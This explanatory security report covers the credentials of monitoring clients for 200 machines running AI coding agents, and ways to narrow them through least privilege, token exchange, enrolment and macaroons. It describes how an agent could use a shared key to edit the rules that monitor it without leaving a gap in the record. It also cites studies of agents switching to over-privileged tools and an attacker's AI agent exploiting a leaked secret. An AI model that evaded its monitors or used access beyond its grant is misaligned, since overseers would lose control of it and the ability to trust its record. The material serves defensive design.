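| Events that arrive | none from machine 17, the usual ones from the others | possibly the usual ones from all 200 |
| Appearance | a gap in the record | an edit made with a valid key |
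| How the company can notice | check which machines have gone quiet | review each edit and ask who made it |

A changed rule may leave no gap in the record, whereas a stopped client leaves one that reviewers can spot by comparing it with the 199 machines still reporting. The clients keep working and sending events, and each applies the new rule because it came from the expected source. The settings history may show the edit, but it looks authorised because the service receives only a key with permission to make it. The audit of overeager agents similarly notes that when an agent uses a colleague's token, its actions are attributed to that colleague. Here, the engineer who created the shared key would probably have to explain an edit she never made.

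A visible gap helps only if somebody looks for it. According to Apollo Research's *Dev containers*, a container that loses its sign-in gives no warning, and nothing from it reaches the service until someone restores access. Apollo Research advises customers to run one agent turn in each new container and confirm that the session arrives. An idle agent also produces no events, so silence alone does not show whether a machine has lost access. Regular health reports from the client, which Superagent's product sends, make silence easier to interpret. A company that never checks for machines that have stopped sending events benefits much less from removing the key than the table suggests, although it still avoids the central change.

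The client needs only permission to read the rules, not the organisation-wide key, because it fetches rules and never has to send one back. Preferences that developers set for themselves stay on their own machines, so they require no permission to edit the central rules.

Another reason to protect the master copy of the central rules is that every running client fetches it regularly, so a bad edit spreads to all of them. If one machine's copy becomes corrupted, the next fetch replaces it with the company's version.

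### The other 199 machines

A key that works across the whole organisation should stay off monitored machines even if no agent ever misbehaves, because thieves, dishonest technicians and malicious software can also copy a key from a machine. If 200 machines hold the same key, the company's security depends on the least secure of them.

If each of 200 machines independently has a probability *p* of leaking its copy of the key in a given year, the probability that at least one copy leaks that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200. This is about 18 percent if *p* is one in a thousand, and about 87 percent if *p* is one in a hundred.

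These values of *p* are illustrative. Machines with the same agent and installation script tend to fail together, so a year without any leak is more likely than the formula gives, but so are several leaks at once. If each machine had its own key, a leak would be just as likely, but the leaked key would give no authority over the other machines.

Nobody has measured *p* for monitoring keys, but there is evidence that coding agents help secrets spread. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, a security company, found public copies of this file in 103,617 code repositories. The copies in 1,994 of them, about 2 percent, together exposed 2,539 secrets.

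Those repositories are not a sample of company machines, and most of the affected ones belong to individual developers. Still, they show that a secret can end up where nobody meant to put it. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of shared code, but that protection does not carry over when a project moves to another machine. Apiiro also found that common scanning tools often miss passwords inside saved commands.

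Attackers can misuse a leaked secret very quickly. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, an attacker's AI agent found a leaked secret in public code and signed in with it. Help Net Security reports that the agent was taking data from a store of other secrets five minutes after it began searching. It also corrected an early error without human help in about 28 seconds. The FBI reported that some intrusions with the same tool went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

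Speed matters more with a shared key because the key is awkward to revoke. Cancelling it disconnects all 200 clients from the service until somebody installs a replacement on each machine, but leaving it active in the meantime lets the attacker keep reading events and editing rules. The engineer might have only minutes to decide. If each machine had its own key, she could cancel one and disconnect only that machine.

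The key's read access is dangerous in itself, because the record can contain secrets that agents have come across. If NordLayer's assistant had been one of the 200 agents in the example, the record might have contained the same production passwords 10 times, readable from machines whose users had never had access to the production systems. Anyone who can read all the events also learns more as the company records its agents more thoroughly.

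NIST's catalogue restricts reading as well as editing. SPARTA, a security resource for space systems, reproduces the relevant control in *AU-9(6)*, which gives a chosen subset of privileged users read-only access to audit information. In the example, the 200 machines became readers without anyone deciding that their agents needed the information.

### A team of one

A person who works alone, with one computer and one coding agent, has much less reason to keep the organisation-wide key off the monitored machine. The key gives access to no other machines. She is also the reviewer, the rule editor and the key administrator, so duties cannot be separated between people, and a control meant to stop one person from acting without an accomplice has no purpose.

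She and the agent are still two parties, and the organisation-wide key lets the agent change rules that she set. Giving the client a narrower key is little trouble for her if her monitoring product offers one, but it may achieve little, because she probably edits the rules from the computer the agent runs on. Watcher's development containers reuse the developer's sign-in from the host machine so that she has to sign in only once. Apollo Research considers this appropriate when the workspace is trusted. If the sign-in carries her administrator's powers and the agent can read it, the agent can use it to change the rules even when the client's key is narrow.

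To close this gap, she would have to do her administration from a different device, or from a user account that the agent cannot read. This is a small nuisance each time she edits a rule, but for someone working alone, that separation probably matters more than which key the client holds.

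## Least privilege applied to an AI agent's credentials

If the company takes the organisation-wide key off machine 17, the monitoring client there still needs a key to report to the service. Under the principle of least privilege, that key should permit only what the client's job requires. Limiting it this way is fairly easy because the client does the same job every day. The coding agent's own credentials, such as those for code repositories and databases, are much harder to limit because nobody knows in advance what each task will require.

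### What the principle requires

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle that a program or user should have only the privileges its job requires. This applies even to trustworthy programs, because they can still contain faults or fall under someone else's control. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, since an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons.

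Least privilege is broader than "need to know", a rule that people may read only the information their work requires. Suppose the client on machine 17 had a key that let it read and edit the rules but not read other machines' events. The key would satisfy need to know, because the client has to read the rules to apply them, but it would break least privilege, because the client never has to edit them.

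A short lifetime is not enough either, because it does not limit what someone can do with a working key. If the organisation-wide key expired after an hour, anyone who obtained a fresh copy could still read every event and edit all 30 rules during that hour. Expiry is still useful because it makes old copies unusable.

### Five dimensions of a key

A company can separately limit an agent's privilege by operation, object, lifetime, holder and purpose. The first three correspond to a key's permissions, reach and lifetime, which many services can already check. The holder is the program or person that may use the key, together with whoever it acts for. The purpose is the task for which the company granted the key. Holder and purpose are harder to limit because a bearer key doesn't prove who is using it, on whose behalf, or for what task.

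*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that services should also check whose authority an agent is using and for what task. The person who requested the work, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the key and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid key shows that somebody once granted a permission, but not that the person behind this request wanted this action. Surapani and colleagues therefore want services to decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the session.

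### The smallest key for machine 17

An engineer can work out the fewest permissions the client's key needs by asking what would stop working without each of the organisation-wide key's four permissions.

- Write events: without this permission, nothing from machine 17 would reach the service. The client needs it, but only for machine 17's events.
- Read all events: reviewers read events with their own credentials, so the client can do without this.
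- Read the rules: without this permission, the client would never learn of an edit and would continue to apply old rules. It needs the finished settings for machine 17.
- Edit the rules: the client can do without this too.

Two permissions remain, and taking away either would stop part of the client's work. The other dimensions narrow the key further.

| Dimension | Organisation-wide key | Key for the client on machine 17 |
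|---|---|---|
| Operation | write events, read events, read rules, edit rules | write events, read rules |
| Object | all 200 machines and all 30 rules | machine 17's events and the rules that apply to it |
| Lifetime | until somebody revokes it | 24 hours, with automatic renewal |
| Holder | anyone with a copy | the client on machine 17 |
| Purpose | none stated | reporting on machine 17's agent and applying the rules to it |

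Some of the 30 rules send an action to a person for approval, and the client has to receive the decision before it lets the agent continue. If the service sends the decision as a reply to the client's request, two permissions are enough. If the client has to look it up in the record, it also needs permission to read machine 17's events. The minimum permissions therefore depend partly on how the vendor built the service. Some products require more, as Watcher does when its client has to block actions in a container.

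The 24-hour lifetime is a compromise. With a shorter one, a stolen copy of the key would stop working sooner, but the client would also lose access sooner if renewal failed. A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* had a major outage because an AI agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. A monitoring client with an expired key would also fail without anyone noticing, so the company needs an alert for failed renewals as well as an expiry date.

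The company has to enforce the limit in the holder row outside the key, by storing the key where the coding agent's account cannot read it. The service cannot check why a request was sent, but narrow permissions largely enforce the limit in the purpose row, because a key that can only write machine 17's events and fetch its rules has few uses besides monitoring machine 17.

### Why the agent's own credentials are harder

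A coding agent's work changes from one task to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools in that repository.

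A read-only token for that repository would be enough for the summary. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Some needs also become clear only while the agent works, for example when a fault turns out to come from a different project. A developer can issue a new token each time or a single broad one, which causes fewer interruptions.

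Developers commonly granted broad permissions before AI agents came into use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. They also cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. These figures suggest that developers rarely trim permissions when extra ones cause no visible trouble, although neither figure measures AI agents.

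In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions grow. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the agent only has to look for problems. When the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, it grants a role with write access, often broader than intended, and never reviews it. Permissions also add up across systems. Access to email, files, support tickets or code may seem reasonable in each case, but an agent with access to all of them can combine information and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

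### Permissions by agent, by role and by task

A company can set an agent's permissions once at deployment, by role, or separately for each task. For human employees, companies mostly chose roles, because an administrator would otherwise have to adjust each person's access several times a day. Noyan argues that agents are different because their tasks arrive as text. Software can read the text and choose the permissions in well under a second.

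Noyan tested least privilege on 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it required, from a set of 15 that included reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions, then tested it on the other 100. A department's role set the upper limit on permissions, and the model chose from within that limit.

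To compare the schemes, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points of exposure. The table shows how much of that exposure each scheme removed and how many tasks lost a permission they needed.

| Basis for permissions | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission for every agent | 0% | 0 of 100 |
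| Role | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Role and task | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

Choosing by task removed about three times as much exposure as choosing by role, but it would have interrupted almost a quarter of legitimate work. Before the test, Noyan had decided that use in a real company would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a necessary permission and precision to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, denied a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks at its standard setting but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

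Noyan acknowledges that the exposure score counts every permission removed, including those a task needed, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. Adding the role limit to the small model raised its score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely because two tasks lost a permission they needed. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the rate of false denials. Still, most of the reduction came from removing permissions that tasks did not need. After scoping, an average task kept 4.85 of the 31 points, and only about half a point was for permissions it did not need.

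Much of the remaining excess arose because the listed permissions were too coarse. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, partly because it covered both harmless and highly sensitive tables. Even a better model could not have granted access to one kind without the other, because a single permission covered both. Watcher's single permission for changing settings is too coarse in the same way.

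Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting an outside website. Adding these rules to the small model removed nothing further. With only the role limits and no model, the rules reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks used only one permission from a forbidden pair. The rules would probably have worked better if they had applied when an agent tried to use both permissions, rather than when it held both, but Noyan did not test this.

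All 600 descriptions were synthetic and legitimate. The model chooses permissions from the description, so someone who can alter it may be able to obtain more permissions than the task requires. The role limit contributed little to the score, but it matters more in that case because it doesn't depend on the description.

### How agents choose between tools

A company could instead grant broad permissions and trust the agent to use them sparingly. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models behave under that arrangement in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario had one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three of the tools had ordinary privileges and three had more than the task required. For example, an agent checking a calendar might choose between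 a tool that reads only the calendar and one that also opens email and files.

Each agent had five turns, and the ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

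Agents often switched to a more privileged tool after an error message about a lost connection, even though the error had nothing to do with privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a more privileged tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. A company that tests its agents only when every service is working would miss most of this behaviour.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues examined two models before and after training that taught them to refuse harmful requests. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is understandable, since the requests in these scenarios are harmless and only the privileges used to carry them out are excessive. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0%.

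The models may not have known which tools carried the most privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 544 scenarios with eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10". Other runs added an instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry tools at the same level after a failure. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were as follows.

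| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool too early | Used a stronger tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early use of stronger tools, but they mostly delayed that use rather than preventing it. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried an ordinary tool, received an error and turned to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used the same stronger one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

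The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with the tools' typical response times, no model chose a stronger tool early any less often, and some did so more often.

Avoiding stronger tools sometimes meant finishing fewer tasks. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised completion to 32.0% because it told the model to retry. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, labels reduced completion from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because the model began calling tools that did not exist.

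Both studies used simulated tools, and real tasks seldom come with three equally good ordinary alternatives. The models tested are also not the newest. Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 but used the later Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels. The exact rates will soon be out of date, but having a permission will still be different from using it well. In five of the eight models, even the best combination left more than two-thirds of tasks either unfinished or finished with a stronger tool. An agent whose key lacks the stronger permission cannot use that tool, which is why the researchers treat labels as an addition to enforced limits, not a replacement.

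### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic permissions, which grow for a short time and then shrink again, because a key that is always narrow interrupts work and one that is always broad is dangerous. The agent starts with a small baseline and may ask for more within an outer limit, called an envelope, that its owner sets. A separate trusted service grants each extra permission as an expiring lease and counts it against a budget. The organisation also forbids certain combinations of permissions outright.

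The price depends on what the permission allows, how close the agent is to a forbidden combination and how often it has asked before. In the proposal's notation, the cost per minute is:

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

Here *w* is the power of each extra permission. The paper's suggested values are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains.

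The main forbidden combination is text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The value of *s* is 1.5 when one of these parts is present and 3 when two are, and the service never grants the third. It also counts parts from earlier in the session, because an agent that has read private data may still have that data after it loses permission to read more.

In one worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, which count as text from strangers, so permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code adds the second part of the combination, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes to find the fault, then holds both permissions for six minutes to fix it, uses 93 units, including a small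 surcharge for the second request. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240. The agent's budget holds 600 units and regains 5 a minute. If it runs out, the agent loses all permissions above its baseline.

These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, so they explain the mechanism but don't show that it works. The proposal's central hypothesis is that agents will choose less privilege if they can see what it costs. The experiment with labelled tools is a partial test of this hypothesis and gives it qualified support. Visible costs changed the order in which agents tried their tools, but without an instruction most models still eventually used a stronger one. Nobody has yet tested the enforced budget.

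Elastic permissions would also have drawbacks. A legitimate job, such as moving private code into a public project, could involve all three parts of the forbidden combination, so a person would have to approve an exception. Someone who gained influence over the agent could use up its budget and stop its real work. The budget limits how much extra permission an agent holds and for how long, but not how much harm it does in that time, and a few seconds may be enough to disclose a secret. The paper recommends forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

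The scheme assumes that the agent can act only through permissions that the trusted service issued. An organisation-wide key in a file on machine 17 would break this assumption, because the agent could use it without asking for a lease or spending any of its budget.

### Guidance and practice

Official guidance on agents mostly agrees on the principle of least privilege. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises companies not to let agents run with administrator privileges. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends checking an agent's access before each tool runs and limiting how often it can call tools. These recommendations follow the same principle as AC-6, NIST's general least-privilege control.

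Microsoft's guidance is more detailed and covers all five dimensions. Each agent should have its own identity, a named person responsible for it and a written purpose. Its roles should match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and the company should limit them by resource, data type and operation. An agent that both investigates and repairs problems should use separate roles for reading and writing. The company should keep the agent's identity stable but make any additional permission expire when the work ends. Microsoft also warns against relying on a prompt, or on a belief that the agent will only do certain things, instead of enforcing limits.

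Several parties have to cooperate to follow this advice. The developer of an agent can build in permissions for each task, but the company that deploys it decides which actions require fresh approval. The cloud provider may have to supply the isolated environment where the agent runs.

Many organisations do not yet apply least privilege to their agents. In May and June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies. According to Help Net Security, 40% of the developers gave agents access to systems and secrets that continued after the task ended. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them. Among developers who used agents, 33% reported a breach or security incident at their company involving an over-privileged "non-human identity". That term also covers ordinary automated accounts, so the figure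 doesn't measure incidents caused by AI agents.

Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code that year, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Secrets with excessively long lifetimes made up 60% of the policy violations GitGuardian recorded. The company recommends giving each agent its own key with an enforced expiry date.

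Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, since GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and 1Password is building a broker that issues credentials to agents. The survey depends on what staff remember and choose to report. The leak counts include many secrets unrelated to agents and give little indication of how much access each leaked key granted. Both sources are still reasonable evidence that long-lived credentials are common and that many of them leak, as one would expect from GitHub's older over-privileged workflows.

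### Interrupted work and tired approvers

The best argument against tight permissions is that they stop agents from doing useful work and leave people to handle requests for more access. Noyan's results support this argument. Suppose each of the 200 agents starts 10 tasks a day and 23% of those tasks lose a permission they need. The company would receive 460 access requests a day. At two minutes each, they would take more than 15 hours of staff time, and the agents would sit idle while they waited.

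People who face many permission requests are likely to stop reading them carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But an approver who says yes to nearly everything provides little protection. Tight scoping can even lead to broad access, because approvers tired of requests may grant a broad permission just to stop them.

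A company can reduce the burden by asking for approval only before actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data, exporting it or changing permissions, as Microsoft advises. It can also combine related requests, so that an owner sees one unusual request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. If an agent needs the same extra permission in most of its tasks, its owner can consider adding it to the baseline. Noyan also describes an observe-only mode, in which the system records the permissions it would have denied but lets the task continue. This mode gives no immediate protection, but the company can see how much work a limit would interrupt before enforcing it.

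The objection is much weaker against narrowing the monitoring client's key, because the client needs the same two permissions on every task and never has to request more. For the agent's working credentials, the objection is a good reason to start with limits by role, which interrupted only 2 of Noyan's 100 test tasks, and to grant rarer permissions temporarily. Limits chosen automatically for each task could run in observe-only mode until they would deny far fewer legitimate requests.

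## Exchanging a powerful key for narrow per-agent keys

The monitoring client on machine 17 needs only two of the organisation-wide key's four permissions, and only for its own machine. A company can use the organisation-wide key to obtain a narrower one for each machine, in four steps:

1. A trusted party, such as the engineer or a program she has set up, proves its authority to the issuer by signing in or presenting the powerful key.
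2. It names the machine or agent that will use the new key and asks for particular permissions, a reach and a lifetime.
3. The issuer checks that the request does not exceed the original authority.
4. The issuer creates the new key and returns it.

The powerful key normally keeps working after the exchange, so the company still has to revoke it or store it somewhere safe.

### Conditions for narrowing

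Call the original key O and the new key N. Let P be a key's set of permissions, R its reach and t the time at which it expires. The new key is no wider than the original if:

- P(N) ⊆ P(O)
- R(N) ⊆ R(O)
- t(N) ≤ t(O)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. The new key must also be unable to widen its own scope. Its holder may be able to create further keys, but each of those must meet the same conditions relative to N, so no key in the chain can be wider than the one it came from.

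These conditions only set an upper limit on what the new key can do and how long it lasts. A second organisation-wide key, identical to the first, would meet all of them because every set is a subset of itself, so somebody still has to ask for a narrower key. The organisation-wide key in the example has no expiry date, so any date meets the condition on time, and the company has to choose the 24-hour lifetime itself.

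When a key allows different operations on different objects, checking permissions and reach separately can approve a new key with access that the original lacks. Suppose a key can read machine 17's events and write machine 18's. Its permissions are {read, write} and its reach is {17, 18}. A request for a key that writes machine 17's events passes both checks, although the original key can't write them. A careful issuer therefore compares pairs of operation and object, and rejects "write, machine 17" because the original key doesn't allow that pair.

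SurrealDB's *API keys and delegation* describes Spectron, a product that stores memories for AI agents and prevents a key from creating one with broader access. Labels on each key limit which memories it covers. A key labelled with the organisation "acme" and the agent "planner" can create another key with the extra label "search", which limits the new key to one of that agent's tools. If the original key is used to request a key labelled only "acme", Spectron rejects the request because the new key would cover every agent in the organisation.

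SurrealDB considers a separate permission to create keys unnecessary, since holders can only create keys narrower than their own, which give them no extra access. This holds for scope, but a new key can also make access last longer. SurrealDB's rule compares scopes and doesn't mention expiry dates, so someone whose key expires within the hour might be able to create one that lasts a month. Operators can prevent this by capping the lifetime of every key or by stopping holders from creating keys.

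### Enrolment

Enrolment gives a new machine its own key without putting a powerful key on it. Probo's *Device Agent Authentication* describes this process for a client program that reports whether company computers have protections such as disk encryption. An administrator creates a record for the machine and receives an enrolment token. The client sends the token to the server once. The server deletes the token and replies with a device key, which the client sends with every later request. An unused token expires after seven days by default.

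The administrator uses her authority before the machine is involved, so the machine receives only a token it can exchange for one device's key. If someone else uses a stolen token first, the real client's attempt fails, which gives the administrator a reason to investigate.

The device key allows only a few actions, for a single machine. According to Probo's *Device Agent Endpoints*, the client uses it to send regular heartbeats, report the results of its checks and remove the machine from the service. The server refuses to activate a machine if another one in the organisation already has the same hardware identifier, which would catch two laptops set up from one disk image. The key has no expiry date, so it works until an administrator revokes it or the client removes the machine.

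With StepSecurity, a program that runs on GitHub's automation service or in Amazon's cloud can do without even the enrolment token. Those platforms can issue a signed statement of which program is running and where. StepSecurity exchanges the statement for a key that lasts at most an hour, so the machine stores no long-lived secret. The administrator lists the programs that qualify in a policy. Any field she leaves empty matches everything, so a policy that names only the organisation would give keys to all its workflows. An ordinary laptop can't get such a statement from either platform, so a company with 200 laptops would probably use enrolment tokens.

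### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, set out a standard request for exchanging one token for another. It has these main fields:

| Field | Required | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | yes | states that this is a token exchange |
| subject_token | yes | identifies the party on whose behalf the request is made |
| actor_token | no | identifies the party that will act |
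| resource, audience | no | name the services where the new token will be used |
| scope | no | lists the permissions wanted |
| requested_token_type | no | states what kind of token to return |

Another field gives the type of each token the requester submits. A request that lists several services and several scopes is a request for every scope at every service, which can easily be more than the requester intended.

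The standard distinguishes two ways for an agent to act for a developer. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the service that receives it cannot tell the agent from the developer. With delegation, the token identifies the developer as the subject and records the agent in a field called "act". If that agent passes the work to a second agent, the second becomes the current actor and the first moves to a nested "act" field. The service bases its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as history. Another field, "may_act", can specify in advance who is allowed to act for somebody.

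RFC 8693 allows the new token to be narrower than the original but does not require it. It suggests limiting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leaves the security characteristics of tokens to whoever builds the system. In one of its examples, the new token carries the same three scopes as the original and outlasts it. The original has about ten minutes left when the exchange happens, and the new one lasts an hour.

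The standard also does not link the two tokens after the exchange, so revoking the original need not revoke the new one, although an implementation can arrange this. A company that buys a product because it "supports token exchange" should therefore ask the vendor whether the issuer rejects requests for more access than the original token allows, and whether revoking the original also revokes the new token.

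Systems differ in how they record who acts for whom. In the April draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications supply useful parts, including the "act" claim, but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across organisations.

### Intersection

An issuer can also enforce narrowing without rejecting anything, by granting only what two sets of permissions have in common. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this for temporary credentials. A role has a policy that sets out what it allows, and a program that takes on the role can submit a second policy for its own session:

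A(session) = A(role) ∩ A(session policy)

Here A is the set of permitted operations on particular objects, and ∩ means the items that appear in both sets. In an example from AWS, a role may fetch, store and delete files in one storage area. If the session policy lists only fetching and storing, the session can't delete files. Listing an operation the role lacks wouldn't grant it to the session, because a permission must appear in both sets.

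The session policy is optional, however, and a program that submits none gets everything the role allows.

HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* applies the same idea to a coding agent, using Vault, a service that stores secrets. In the tutorial's fictional company, a developer called Danielle can read and write both repository tokens and production passwords. She wants an agent to do a first review of proposed code changes, which requires only one repository token. Vault allows the agent's request only if three controls all permit it: Danielle's policy, the operator's limit on this agent, and the list of permissions in the session's token. The tutorial tests four requests.

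| Request | Danielle's policy | Agent's ceiling | Session's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository token | allows | allows | allows | allowed |
| Write the repository token | allows | forbids | not decisive | refused |
| Read a production password | allows | forbids | not decisive | refused |
| Read the repository token in a session limited to a production password | allows | allows | forbids | refused |

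In the two middle rows, the session's list included the forbidden request. An overly broad list therefore doesn't let the agent exceed its ceiling.

Two of the three controls depend on what the token contains. If the token has no session list, Vault applies only the other two controls. The ceiling applies only if the token names the agent in its "act" field. In HashiCorp's setup, the identity provider doesn't add that field by default, so the operator has to configure a token exchange to add it. An operator who follows the design should check that real tokens contain both the session list and the "act" field. The repository token also needs to be narrow, since Vault doesn't control what the agent does with it after reading it.

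### Macaroons

The methods so far require asking an issuer for each new key or session. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a kind of bearer key that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The service accepts a request only if every caveat holds.

The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret and a message and returns a string of fixed length. Anyone with the secret can compute the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the secret. The service keeps a root key K to itself and computes the first signature from the identifier. Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the secret:

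- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "machine = 17")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation is write events or read rules")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before noon tomorrow")

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, the three caveats in plain text and s₃, but not s₀, s₁ or s₂. When a request arrives with the macaroon, the service repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with s₃ and then checks each caveat against the request.

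To add a restriction, such as a limit on the size of uploads, the holder uses s₃ as the secret, computes s₄ and discards s₃. To remove the time limit, the holder would need s₂, the secret used to produce s₃, and HMAC is designed to prevent anyone from recovering s₂ from s₃. Deleting the caveat's text without changing the signature doesn't help, because the service would then calculate a different signature. Adding a later time limit doesn't help either, because the old one still applies. Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, says the effective expiry time is the earliest of the original and any that holders have added.

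The guarantee covers only the narrowed copy. Anyone who kept the earlier macaroon still has its wider permissions, so a company that derives machine 17's key on machine 17 has already put the wider key on that machine. Because holders can derive new macaroons privately, the service has no list of them. It can attribute requests to machine 17 only if a caveat names the machine.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The company could issue keys that work only with a recent statement from its register of machines. If somebody steals machine 17, the register stops issuing statements for it, and the key stops working when the last statement expires. The statement is itself a macaroon, and the monitoring service can verify its signature without a direct relationship with the register.

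Only the service that created an HMAC-based macaroon can verify it, though Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant without this limit. Madden mainly objects that macaroons have no formal standard and that few people like the library most implementations follow. Macaroons are most attractive when a program often has to pass on a small part of its authority. A monitoring client needs the same two permissions every day, so an ordinary issuer is enough.

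### The exchange for 200 machines

Suppose the engineer's monitoring service lets a key's holder issue narrower keys and checks the conditions properly.

She first sets up a broker, a trusted service that issues the machines' keys, on a server where no AI agent runs. The broker only gives out permission to write events and read rules, so it does not need the organisation-wide key. Its own key can have just those two permissions for all 200 machines. A key cannot grant permissions it lacks, so the broker cannot create one that reads other machines' records or edits rules. The broker is still an attractive target, but an attacker who stole its key could do less than with the organisation-wide key.

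The move then goes machine by machine:

1. The engineer registers machine 17 with the broker and receives a single-use enrolment token.
2. The new installation script runs on machine 17. It contains the token and no other secret.
3. The client sends the token to the broker, which marks it as used.
4. The broker asks the monitoring service for a key that can write machine 17's events and read its rules for 24 hours. The service compares the request with the broker's key and issues the new one.
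5. The client stores its key under an account that the coding agent cannot read.
6. The engineer runs one agent turn and confirms that its events arrive under the new key. The script then deletes the old key from the machine.

After repeating this 200 times, she still has to revoke the organisation-wide key to protect the company. Until she does, any surviving copy, perhaps in a backup or an old installation script, has all four permissions. SurrealDB recommends checking when an old key was last used before deleting it. Here, the check would show that some machine still depends on the shared key but not which one, so she also needs the broker's list of machines that haven't enrolled. Some laptops may have been switched off for more than a week and need new tokens.

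She should also review every rule edit made while the machines shared a key, because the service cannot identify which machine made each one. If the old key could create other keys, she has to look for those too, since revoking the old key may not disable them.

Where the exchange runs matters as much as what it produces. If the installation script instead carried the organisation-wide key to each machine, exchanged it there and deleted it, machine 17 would end up with the same narrow key, but it would also have held the organisation-wide key for a time.

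| Where the exchange runs | What machine 17 holds before it | What machine 17 holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| On machine 17 | the organisation-wide key | the narrow key, and possibly traces of the powerful one |
| On the broker, with enrolment | a single-use token | the narrow key |
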